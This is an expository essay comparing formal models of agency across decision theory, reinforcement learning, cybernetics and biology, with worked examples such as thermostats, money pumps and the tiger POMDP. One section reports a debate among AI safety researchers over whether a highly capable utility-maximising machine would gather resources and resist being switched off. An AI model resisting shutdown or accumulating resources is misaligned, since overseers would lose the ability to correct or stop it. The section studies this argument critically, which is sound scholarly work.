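# Formal models of agency in decision theory, reinforcement learning, cybernetics and biology, and where they disagree

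## What does a formal model of agency have to specify?

A formal model of agency is a mathematical account of what it takes for something to act in pursuit of a goal. Economists and many philosophers treat an agent as a maximiser of expected utility. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, an agent is a program that learns from reward. In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, it is a regulator that holds some quantity steady, and some biologists reserve the word for systems that keep themselves in existence. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as "a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal", which is roughly what these accounts have in common. They mostly agree about human beings but disagree about simpler things.

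The stock example is a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching a heater on below that temperature and off above it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat it as a borderline case because describing it as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the room close to 20"). Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, do not count it as an agent, because it would follow the same rule if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that the purpose belongs to whoever designed or uses the thermostat. They all know how a thermostat works, so studying its mechanism further will not settle the disagreement. They differ over the criterion of agency, the condition a system has to meet to count as an agent under a given model.

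Definitions in words tend to hide that criterion. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed eight of them, including one from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They objected that such definitions borrow "perceiving", "acting" and "goal" from ordinary speech, when these words themselves need explaining.

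### Four questions

Barandiaran and colleagues reduced the common idea of agency to a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They then developed a much more demanding biological theory, in which an agent has to generate its own identity and norms, but the three conditions in this definition are useful without it. Abel and colleagues split one of the conditions in two, and each of the resulting four can be turned into a question about any model.

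A formal model of agency has to specify what separates the system from its surroundings. The agent is the system whose agency is in question, the environment is everything it exchanges inputs and outputs with, and the boundary is the division between them. A thermostat's boundary could be drawn around the unit on the wall, which makes the output the position of a switch, or around the unit and the heater, which makes the output heat. If the boundary also includes the person who chose 20 degrees, the goal is inside it too. In reinforcement learning, the modeller draws the boundary in advance, whereas the biological models are meant to derive it from the system's own workings.

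A formal model of agency has to specify what makes the system the source of its actions. Abel and colleagues contrast a wall collapsing under a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings, where the movement starts in the bird. The source of the energy is a poor guide to where an action starts, because a gliding bird steers with slight movements while the wind supplies most of the energy. Many models label one variable "the action" and let the system set it, which leaves the start of the action unexplained. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes this point about much recent formal work, which models agents from the outside, and argues that explaining how an action starts takes a different approach.

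A model must also specify a goal or norm, which has to be something the system can fail to meet. Following the laws of motion is not a goal for a planet, because the planet cannot fail to follow them. The goal may take the form of a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, a set point such as 20 degrees, or the range of conditions in which an organism survives. However, goals can be too easy to assign. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and that a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A model therefore needs a way to distinguish goals that explain behaviour from goals that only redescribe it.

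Last, a model has to specify how the system's outputs depend on its inputs. It usually does this with a policy, a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, based on what it has observed and done. A thermostat has a simple policy, and it counts as adapting if any dependence of output on input is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change with experience. Much of the disagreement about simple systems comes from writers using different definitions of adapting.

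### Three uses

A model can answer all four questions and still be the wrong tool, because people use models of agency for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to buy insurance wants to know how to choose. An engineer wants a specification she can turn into a working program. A biologist looking through a microscope, or a researcher studying a trained neural network, may want to know whether they are looking at an agent at all.

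Given a decision-maker's options, beliefs and preferences, expected utility theory ranks the options. It is much less useful to a biologist. As Kenton and colleagues observe, economics textbooks specify in advance which entities make the choices, and the rule of maximising expected utility doesn't help to find a chooser in a dish of chemicals. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, discuss the criticism that its formalism focuses on the environment and contains no formal theory of the agent. This matters little to an engineer, who wrote the program and knows which part of it is the agent.

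Recognising agents requires different methods. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) asks what distinguishes a region of space that contains a human from one that does not, given that the same laws of physics hold in both. Orseau and colleagues take a more modest approach and calculate how probable it is, for a given observer, that a system's behaviour comes from an agent rather than a mere mechanism. Their method does not specify what the system ought to do next. A good fit supports an as-if interpretation, meaning a description in terms of beliefs and goals that matches the behaviour but does not imply that the system really has them.

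The word "agent" means different things in different fields. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an agent in economics is always a human decision-maker or a social planner, while in reinforcement learning the agent is the algorithm, and any human present is part of the environment. The same person can therefore be the agent in one paper and part of the environment in another paper about the same situation.

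Two uses can also conflict inside a single theory. Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* discusses an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer a programme that saves 200 of them for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the same programmes are described as 400 deaths for certain, or a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600, people tend to gamble. A theory of how to choose should treat "200 saved" and "400 dead" as the same outcome, because they are, while a theory that predicts choices has to treat them as different outcomes to predict both responses correctly.

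Bermúdez concludes that no version of decision theory can guide, assess and predict action all at once, and that none can do even one of these jobs, because the jobs depend on one another. Buchak finds the first claim mostly convincing and doubts the second. An assessor may use facts that the person choosing did not have, so a theory can be good for assessment but useless in deliberation. That seems right, and it means that a model's failure at recognition is no objection to using it for advice. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, draws a related distinction about utilities. He prefers to treat them as psychologically real when describing people, and as mere representations of preferences when saying how people should choose.

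### Where the models came from

Each model reflects the problem its inventors were working on. Expected utility began with gambling. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces it from Pascal's 1654 letters to Fermat on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, through Daniel Bernoulli's replacement of money by its usefulness in 1738, to von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) and Savage (1954). Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to recover a person's utilities from her preferences, and Savage showed how to recover her beliefs as well. Reinforcement learning gradually combined the mathematics of planning, from the operations research of the 1950s, with ideas about trial and error from animal psychology. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced around 2000, came from theoretical computer science and describes what an ideal agent with unlimited computation would do in an unknown computable environment.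 Cybernetics developed in the 1940s among engineers and physiologists who wanted to talk about purpose without assuming a conscious mind or an outside designer. Empowerment comes from artificial life research. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as a measure of how much a creature or robot can affect what it will later sense, whatever its task. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed autopoiesis in the early 1970s to say what distinguishes a living thing from other matter. Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his collaborators wanted one principle for both perception and action in the brain, and later applied it far beyond brains.

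### The mathematics

Most of the examples use the room with the thermostat. Suppose the room is cold one minute in five and warm otherwise, and the thermostat's sensor is right nine times in ten, whether the room is cold or warm.

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of the B cases in which A also holds: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Here P(reads cold | cold) = 0.9. What a user would like to know is the reverse, how likely the room is to be cold when the sensor reads "cold", and Bayes' rule turns the one into the other:

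P(cold | reads cold) = P(reads cold | cold) × P(cold) / P(reads cold)

The sensor correctly reads "cold" in 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all minutes and mistakenly reads "cold" in 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of them, for a total of 0.26. The probability that the room is cold when the sensor reads "cold" is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The probability before the reading, 0.2, is the prior, and the probability after it, 0.69, is the posterior. A belief state is a probability distribution over hidden states that is updated in this way after each observation. The same rule also applies to hypotheses about what kind of thing one is watching, which is how Orseau and colleagues use it.

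Expected value is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands between two squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0, choosing right has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left has 0.30. A mouse that maximises expected value therefore chooses right. If the probability of cheese on the right falls to 0.1, the two expected values swap and the mouse chooses left.

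A Markov process is a sequence of states in which the present state contains everything from the past that matters for predicting the future. Suppose a cold room is still cold a minute later with probability 0.6, and a warm room turns cold with probability 0.1, regardless of what happened earlier. In the long run the room is cold one minute in five, since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the next minute also depended on whether a window was open, "cold" and "warm" would no longer be enough, and the modeller would have to add the window to the state. The modeller therefore partly decides what counts as a state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how a game theorist starts from the full tree of possible histories and groups them into states, while a reinforcement learning researcher starts from the states and unrolls them into a tree.

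Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before it is observed. In bits, it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The room's state has an entropy of 0.72 bits, less than the coin's because "warm" is a good guess. If the room were always warm, the entropy would be zero.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Individual readings can still increase uncertainty. A "cold" reading raises the uncertainty about the room from 0.72 to 0.89 bits, because it moves the probability that the room is cold from 0.2 to 0.69, which is closer to an even bet. A "warm" reading cuts the uncertainty to 0.18 bits. Weighted by how often each reading occurs, the remaining uncertainty is 0.36 bits, so the mutual information between sensor and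 room is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits. It would be 0.72 bits for a perfect sensor and zero for a stuck one. Because mutual information is the same in both directions, it cannot show by itself which of two coupled things is driving the other. A model that uses it to measure control therefore has to add an assumption about which variable the system is free to set.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)). If P is the true distribution, the divergence is the average penalty, in bits, for predicting with Q instead. If a room is cold 20% of the time, a visitor who assumes each minute that it is cold half the time has an average penalty of 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.28 bits per minute. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. Swapping P and Q in this example gives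 0.32 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Active inference uses it to measure the gap between an agent's approximate beliefs and those Bayes' rule would produce.

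## Is anything that maximises expected utility an agent?

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states of the world and outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the acts are taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, and the states are rain and no rain. Someone who takes the umbrella ends up dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, while someone who leaves it ends up wet if it rains and dry with free hands if it doesn't. If these three outcomes have utilities of 0.6, 0 and 1 respectively, and the probability of rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 and leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A maximiser therefore leaves it at home.

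Utilities cannot be observed directly, so von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, derived them from preferences. Their theorems are a large part of why people expect any sufficiently rational being to maximise expected utility, and this expectation can lead people to treat anything that does so as an agent.

### From preferences to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y". If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the preference is strict, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the person is indifferent. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the four axioms in this form:

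- Completeness: for any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every lottery Z and every p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one is better.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No outcome is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

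Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under X as under Y.

We can find the utility function by asking a few questions. Suppose a tenant prefers a warm flat to a cool one and a cool flat to a freezing one. The ends of the scale are arbitrary, so let u(warm) = 1 and u(freezing) = 0. We offer her a choice between a cool flat for certain and a lottery that gives a warm flat with probability p and a freezing one otherwise, and adjust p until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, then u(cool) = 0.7. The axioms then determine her other choices. For example, a lottery with a 50% chance of warm, 30% of cool and 20% of freezing has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.21 = 0.71, so she must narrowly prefer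 it to the cool flat.

Adding a constant to all three utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves every choice the same. We can therefore say that "cool" is 70% of the way from "freezing" to "warm", but not that "warm" is twice as good as another outcome. The utilities are useful mainly because three numbers summarise an infinite list of choices between lotteries. But maximising expected utility with any three numbers would have satisfied the axioms, even if they ranked the freezing flat highest.

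The tenant knew the probabilities because someone told her. For most things that matter, nobody supplies probabilities, and Savage's theorem doesn't require them. Savage started from a person's preferences over acts, which are functions from states to outcomes, and derived both her probabilities and her utilities. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, lists Savage's seven axioms. Preferences over acts must be complete and transitive, and the person cannot be indifferent between all outcomes. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect the choice between them. An outcome must be equally desirable whichever state it occurs in. (If getting wet is worse on a cold day, the modeller has to split "wet" into two outcomes.) If someone would rather bet on one event than on another, changing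 the prize must not change that preference. If she prefers an act to every outcome another act could produce, she must consider it at least as good as that other act. And the states must divide finely enough that changing an act's outcome on a small enough part of them never overturns a strict preference.

The axiom about prizes allows beliefs to be inferred from choices. Suppose a woman is indifferent between bets on any of the 100 sectors of a wheel, so that each has a probability of 0.01 for her. If she is also indifferent between winning $10 if it rains and winning $10 if the wheel stops in any of 30 given sectors, her probability of rain is 0.3. By Savage's theorem, preferences that satisfy the axioms determine exactly one probability distribution, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit.

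Savage's theory requires a person to rank every function from states to outcomes, including the act of ending up dry with free hands whatever the weather, which nobody in the umbrella example can perform. As Ortega notes, the axioms also imply uncountably many possible states. These requirements are idealisations for a real person, and it is unclear what most of the comparisons would mean for a bacterium.

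### The money pump

The usual argument for obeying the axioms of expected utility theory is that people whose preferences violate them can lose money for nothing. Suppose Dana prefers a rug to a chair, a lamp to the rug, and the chair to the lamp, and would pay a dollar for each swap. If she starts with the chair and $10, she will pay to swap it for the rug, then the lamp, then the chair again, which leaves her with the chair and $7.

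| Trade | Dana gives | Dana gets | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chair and $1 | rug | $9 |
| 2 | rug and $1 | lamp | $8 |
| 3 | lamp and $1 | chair | $7 |

Dana has her chair back but has lost $3. After three rounds she has $1 left. No utility function over the three goods fits her preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(lamp) > u(rug) > u(chair) > u(lamp).

This works less well if Dana looks ahead. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws a similar sequence, at a penny per trade, as a decision tree. Suppose Dana knows there will be three offers and reasons backwards from the last. At the third offer she would swap the lamp for the chair, so accepting the second would leave her with the chair and $7. She would rather stop with the rug and $9. She therefore pays one dollar at the first offer for the rug, which she prefers to her chair, and stops without trading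 back to the chair. Thornley credits Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book with money pumps for each of the four axioms, meant to work on people who know every trade in advance. However, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

Even a flawless money-pump argument would only rule out inconsistent preferences. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the argument with pizza toppings and acknowledges that at least six orderings of three toppings avoid paying for trades that lead back to the starting topping. The argument gives no reason to prefer one of these orderings to another.

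### Where the chooser comes from

Both theorems presuppose a chooser with preferences over options. To apply the axioms to a rock said to "prefer" lying still, an observer would have to know what the rock was choosing between and how it would choose between lotteries over those options. Whoever applies the theorems must specify the agent's boundary and its ability to act.

They also leave open what the numbers are. The tenant's utility of 0.7 summarises her choices and need not correspond to anything in her head. This makes "maximise expected utility" odd advice. If her preferences obey the axioms, she is already doing it, and if they don't, she has no utility function to maximise, so the useful advice would be to obey the axioms.

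Many philosophers have also wanted representation theorems to explain what beliefs and desires are and to prove that rational people maximise expected utility. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) argues that they can do neither. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) accepts part of this criticism, agreeing that the theorems don't show that the probability function built from someone's preferences must match her actual degrees of belief.

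The woman's choices fit a probability of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. But her real degrees of belief could be the squares of these numbers, 0.09 and 0.49, if she weighs outcomes by the square roots of her beliefs. She would make the same choices, though her beliefs add up to 0.58 and so are not probabilities. Savage's uniqueness result does not rule this out, because it covers only representations in which the weights are the beliefs. Preferring one account to the other would take a further argument, perhaps that the second is a needlessly complicated way to think. The theorems therefore support only an as-if interpretation.

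### A utility function for everything

So far the outcomes have been things like flats and furniture. If outcomes can be complete histories, any system with a fixed way of behaving maximises expected utility.

Take a deterministic policy π, one that never chooses at random. A complete history is a record of everything the system observes and does from start to finish. Let H be the set of histories in which every action is the one that π picks, and define

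U(h) = 1 if h is in H, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π produces a history in H whatever the environment does, so its expected utility is 1. U never exceeds 1, so π maximises expected utility. A policy that departs from π in even one situation with a positive probability of arising has an expected utility below 1, so any other maximiser must match π in all such situations.

Suppose a thermostat runs for two minutes, and each minute it reads "cold" or "warm" and then switches the heater on or off. Each minute has four possible combinations of reading and action, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible histories. A working thermostat can produce four of them, one for each sequence of readings, and U assigns 1 to those four and 0 to the other twelve. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats warm rooms, can produce a different set of four, and so can one that is jammed in the off position.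 Each thermostat perfectly maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to its own four histories and 0 to the rest. A rock, whose only output is to stay still, gets 1 for every history it can have. Even a system that acts at random maximises a utility function that gives every history the same number.

Because U scores the whole history, a single departure from π sets the total to 0, so the system has no incentive to depart from it. If the system instead earned 1 point for each action that matched π, and some actions ended the run early, it might collect more points by departing from π once to prolong the run.

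The construction doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their axioms require preferences between lotteries to be consistent with one another, and a record of one action per history contains no choices between lotteries, so it cannot violate them. The construction also accommodates Dana's trades, because the chair she gets back after three trades belongs to a different history from the chair she started with, and she may value having made the trades. The same freedom in describing outcomes helped a descriptive theory account for Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, but without a limit it allows a theory to fit any behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a related result for interpretations that include beliefs.

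### Do coherence arguments make agents of clever machines?

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction against a well-known argument about advanced AI. The argument was that a machine much cleverer than people would not make choices that anyone could exploit, so it would maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off. Shah objected to the last step. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour not directed at any goal, such as that of a robot that only twitches, so maximising a utility function is not enough for having a goal.

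This is logically correct, and his critics mostly accept it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that the argument is technically sound but denies that it settles much. The twitching robot maximises a utility function of ones and zeros, but nobody would use that function to predict its behaviour, because writing it down requires already knowing every twitch. The reply argues that when a utility function is worth using as a model, the behaviour will tend to look goal-directed.

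Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training could produce such a pressure. A process that scores a program by its results will tend to weed out versions that waste effort going in circles, and nothing in the scoring would preserve a preference for doing so. But this adds the premise that people select the machine for its results. Shah did not deny that such premises may be true. Commenting later on Thornley's essay, he wrote that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, and that they do not rest on coherence.

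Another response is to remove the freedom that the construction relies on. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell do this by assigning values only to final states, regardless of the route. Suppose a robot can finish in the kitchen, the hall or the garden, and its starting point determines which two of these it can reach. If it picks the kitchen over the hall, the hall over the garden and the kitchen over the garden, the values 3, 2 and 1 explain all its choices. If it picks the garden over the kitchen instead, its choices form a cycle and no assignment of values fits. To generalise this, Wentworth and Lorell group final states that must have equal value. If the policy is consistent, the revealed preferences between groups contain no cycles, so they can order the groups and use each group's place in the order as its value.

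If utility depends only on the final state, a system can fail to count as a maximiser, which was impossible when utility could depend on the whole history. But people care about how things come about, for example whether they kept a promise, and a utility function over final states cannot express that. The restriction also stops working if the final state includes a record of what happened. A robot that writes each move in a logbook ends in a different state for every route, so a utility function can again assign one to the final state its actual route produces and zero to every other.

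Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument about clever machines, its reliance on "coherence theorems". These supposedly show that an agent that does not fit expected utility theory is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. He examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, for bettors whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

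The weak point is completeness. In Thornley's example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what he calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

There is a money pump for this too. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. She has no objection to either swap, but together they leave her a dollar poorer. Her preferences don't require her to make both, however. Thornley proposes that people like her never choose an option they like strictly less than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, she keeps the album after the first swap, because she has already turned down the egg with a dollar and likes the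 egg alone less.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces her to act against her own preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if she strictly prefers Y to Z and the policy rules out Y because it is worse than X. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. But she would have foreseen that both options were worse than X, so she would not have turned X down.

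Shah thought that Thornley's title claimed too much, and offered a theorem in response. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and no cycle of switches ever makes it pay out money overall. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand money to go from 3 back to 1, since otherwise it would lose money over the three switches. Thornley accepted that this was a theorem about avoiding losses, but pointed out that it rules out cycles without showing that the agent maximises utility. Shah had himself noted that assuming a price for every switch also assumes completeness. By the end they agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or just left out an assumption.

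Thornley seems right that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't require complete preferences. It is less clear how much difference gaps in preferences make to an observer. The woman with the album made the same trades as someone who slightly prefers the album to the egg with the dollar. Only further offers, with slightly improved prizes, would reveal the gap. And if her policy is deterministic, the utility function of ones and zeros makes her a maximiser over histories despite the gaps. This is consistent with Thornley's argument, which concerns her preferences between eggs and albums.

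### The criterion of agency

Under the weak criterion, a system is an agent if its behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Rocks and jammed thermostats meet this criterion, so it does not distinguish agents from other systems.

A more promising, restricted criterion counts a system as an agent if a single utility function over outcomes explains what it does across a range of situations in which it could have done something else, and if that function is much simpler than a list of the system's responses. The function must also favour some outcomes over others, because total indifference is consistent with any behaviour. The rock fails because it can never do anything else. Kenton and colleagues' mouse passes, at least in its icy corridor, because "cheese is good" explains why it heads for whichever side probably has the cheese.

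Whether a thermostat counts as maximising expected utility depends on which outcomes and rooms we consider. If the only outcome is the temperature and every room has a heater, "close to 20 degrees" explains the working thermostat, but "as cold as possible" explains one jammed in the off position equally well. If some rooms have a cooler instead of a heater, both explanations fail, because the working thermostat drives cold rooms further from 20 degrees and the jammed one leaves rooms warmer than they could be. If the outcomes also include the electricity bill, the jammed thermostat counts as a maximiser again, because it keeps the bill as low as possible in every room.

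## What is an agent in reinforcement learning, and where does it end?

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent receives the state of the environment at each step and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over the long run. In one example, a robot collects empty drink cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to recharge. Its reward is 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

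This is a Markov decision process (MDP) because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The model also assumes that the robot always knows its state. A robot that can get lost, or a thermostat with an unreliable sensor, requires a more general model called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

### The parts of a POMDP

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build a POMDP from six parts:

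- S, the possible states of the world.
- A, the actions open to the agent.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s.
- Ω, the observations the agent can make.
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and weight a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the agent values future rewards as if each step had a 10% chance of being the last.

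Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief state b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state s′ after the action, O(s′, a, o) weights that probability by how likely the observation is in s′, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a robot is in a row of four squares, where the third is its goal and the other three look alike. It starts with a probability of one third for each of those three and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If the way is blocked, it stays put. After the move, it doesn't see the goal. Its belief state is now 0.1 for the first square, where it can be only if the move went wrong, and 0.45 each for the second and fourth.

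Kaelbling and colleagues use the fact that a correctly updated belief state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. The agent can therefore forget its history and choose on the basis of b alone. The Bellman equation defines the value of a belief state, meaning the expected discounted reward from there on if the agent acts as well as possible:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

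Here b′ is the belief state that follows action a and observation o. An optimal policy picks an action that achieves the maximum. Some actions achieve it only because they make later choices better informed, and the equation accounts for this without a special term.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent's beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so the reward it expects is also the reward it will get on average, and it can't do well just by believing that it is in a good state.

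### The tiger problem

Their best-known example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives a reward of -100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of -1 and reveals the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

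An agent with no information should not open a door, because the expected reward is (10 − 100) / 2 = −45, far worse than listening. If it listens and hears a growl on the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than listening. A second growl on the left raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is then worth about 6.7. If the second growl had come from the right, the probability would have returned to 0.5, so only the difference between the number of growls on each side matters.

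| Growls on left minus growls on right | Probability that tiger is on left | Value of opening the safer door | Best action in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | open right door |
| +1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | listen |
| −1 | 0.15 | −6.5 | listen |
| −2 | 0.03 | 6.7 | open left door |

The best action also depends on how many actions are left. With one left, the agent should open a door if it is more than 90% sure, since at 90% the expected reward is −1, the same as for listening. With two left, it should listen even at 97%. Opening a door first earns 6.7 on average, but the tiger then moves and the best final action is to listen, which makes the total 5.7. If the agent listens first, it hears a third growl on the left with probability 0.83 and can then open the door for an expected 9.4. Otherwise its confidence falls back to 85% and it listens again. The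 expected total is −1 + 0.83 × 9.4 − 0.17 × 1, or about 6.6.

If the problem goes on indefinitely and the agent discounts later rewards, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of hearing from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose to five growls. They also note that an agent can follow such a policy without calculating any probabilities. For the original problem, a counter with the five settings in the table is enough.

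### When is a machine such an agent?

The counter contains no probabilities, so it is not obvious that it has beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test for when someone can consistently interpret a physical machine as having them. The machine has internal states, inputs and outputs. Its state and input determine its next state, possibly with some randomness, and its state alone determines its output. An interpretation pairs the machine with a POMDP and assigns a belief state ψ(m) to each internal state m. It must meet two conditions:

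- Whenever an input takes the machine from state m to state m′, ψ(m′) is the belief state that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and using the machine's output and the input.
- In every state m, the machine's output is the optimal action in the POMDP for an agent with belief state ψ(m).

If both hold, Biehl and Virgo call the pair of machine and POMDP an agent. The tiger counter meets both conditions when the probabilities in the table are taken as its beliefs. A growl on the left moves the counter from +1 to +2, and Bayes' rule moves the probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.85 to 0.97. After the counter opens a door, it returns to 0, which is correct because the tiger is then equally likely to be on either side.

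The beliefs have to be consistent with one another, but they do not have to be true. The test depends only on the machine, so if somebody moved the counter to an empty building and played growls to it through a loudspeaker, it would still pass, as an agent with false beliefs about a tiger. Kaelbling and colleagues needed a correct model because they wanted policies that work. Biehl and Virgo want to recognise agents, so dropping the requirement seems right, since people with mistaken beliefs are still agents, though it means a machine can pass without achieving anything in the real world.

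The reward is also part of the interpretation. The counter never receives 10 or −100, and no part of it has to represent those numbers. Doubling all the rewards would leave the optimal policy unchanged, so inspecting the counter couldn't reveal which set of rewards was the right one. But the agent in Sutton and Barto's loop needs to receive rewards to learn from them. Biehl and Virgo's definition doesn't require learning, so a trained program that no longer changes can qualify as an agent.

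The room from the first worked example shows how demanding exact updating is. Ignoring the effect of the heater, one "cold" reading raises the probability that the room is cold from 0.2 to 0.69, and another a minute later raises it to 0.88. A thermostat whose only internal state is the position of its switch is in the same state after both readings, so it cannot represent both beliefs. It therefore fails the condition when paired with an accurate model of its sensor. It meets the condition if it is interpreted as an agent that overestimates its sensor's reliability. When it is paired with a POMDP in which the sensor is perfect and the reward favours heating cold rooms and leaving warm ones alone, a single "cold" reading makes it certain that the room is cold, and a second leaves that belief unchanged.

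Biehl and Virgo accept that their definition excludes approximate inference. This is a serious limit, because solving POMDPs exactly quickly becomes impractical as the number of states and steps grows. A robot that came very close to the right beliefs and the best actions would not meet the definition when paired with the POMDP its engineers had in mind.

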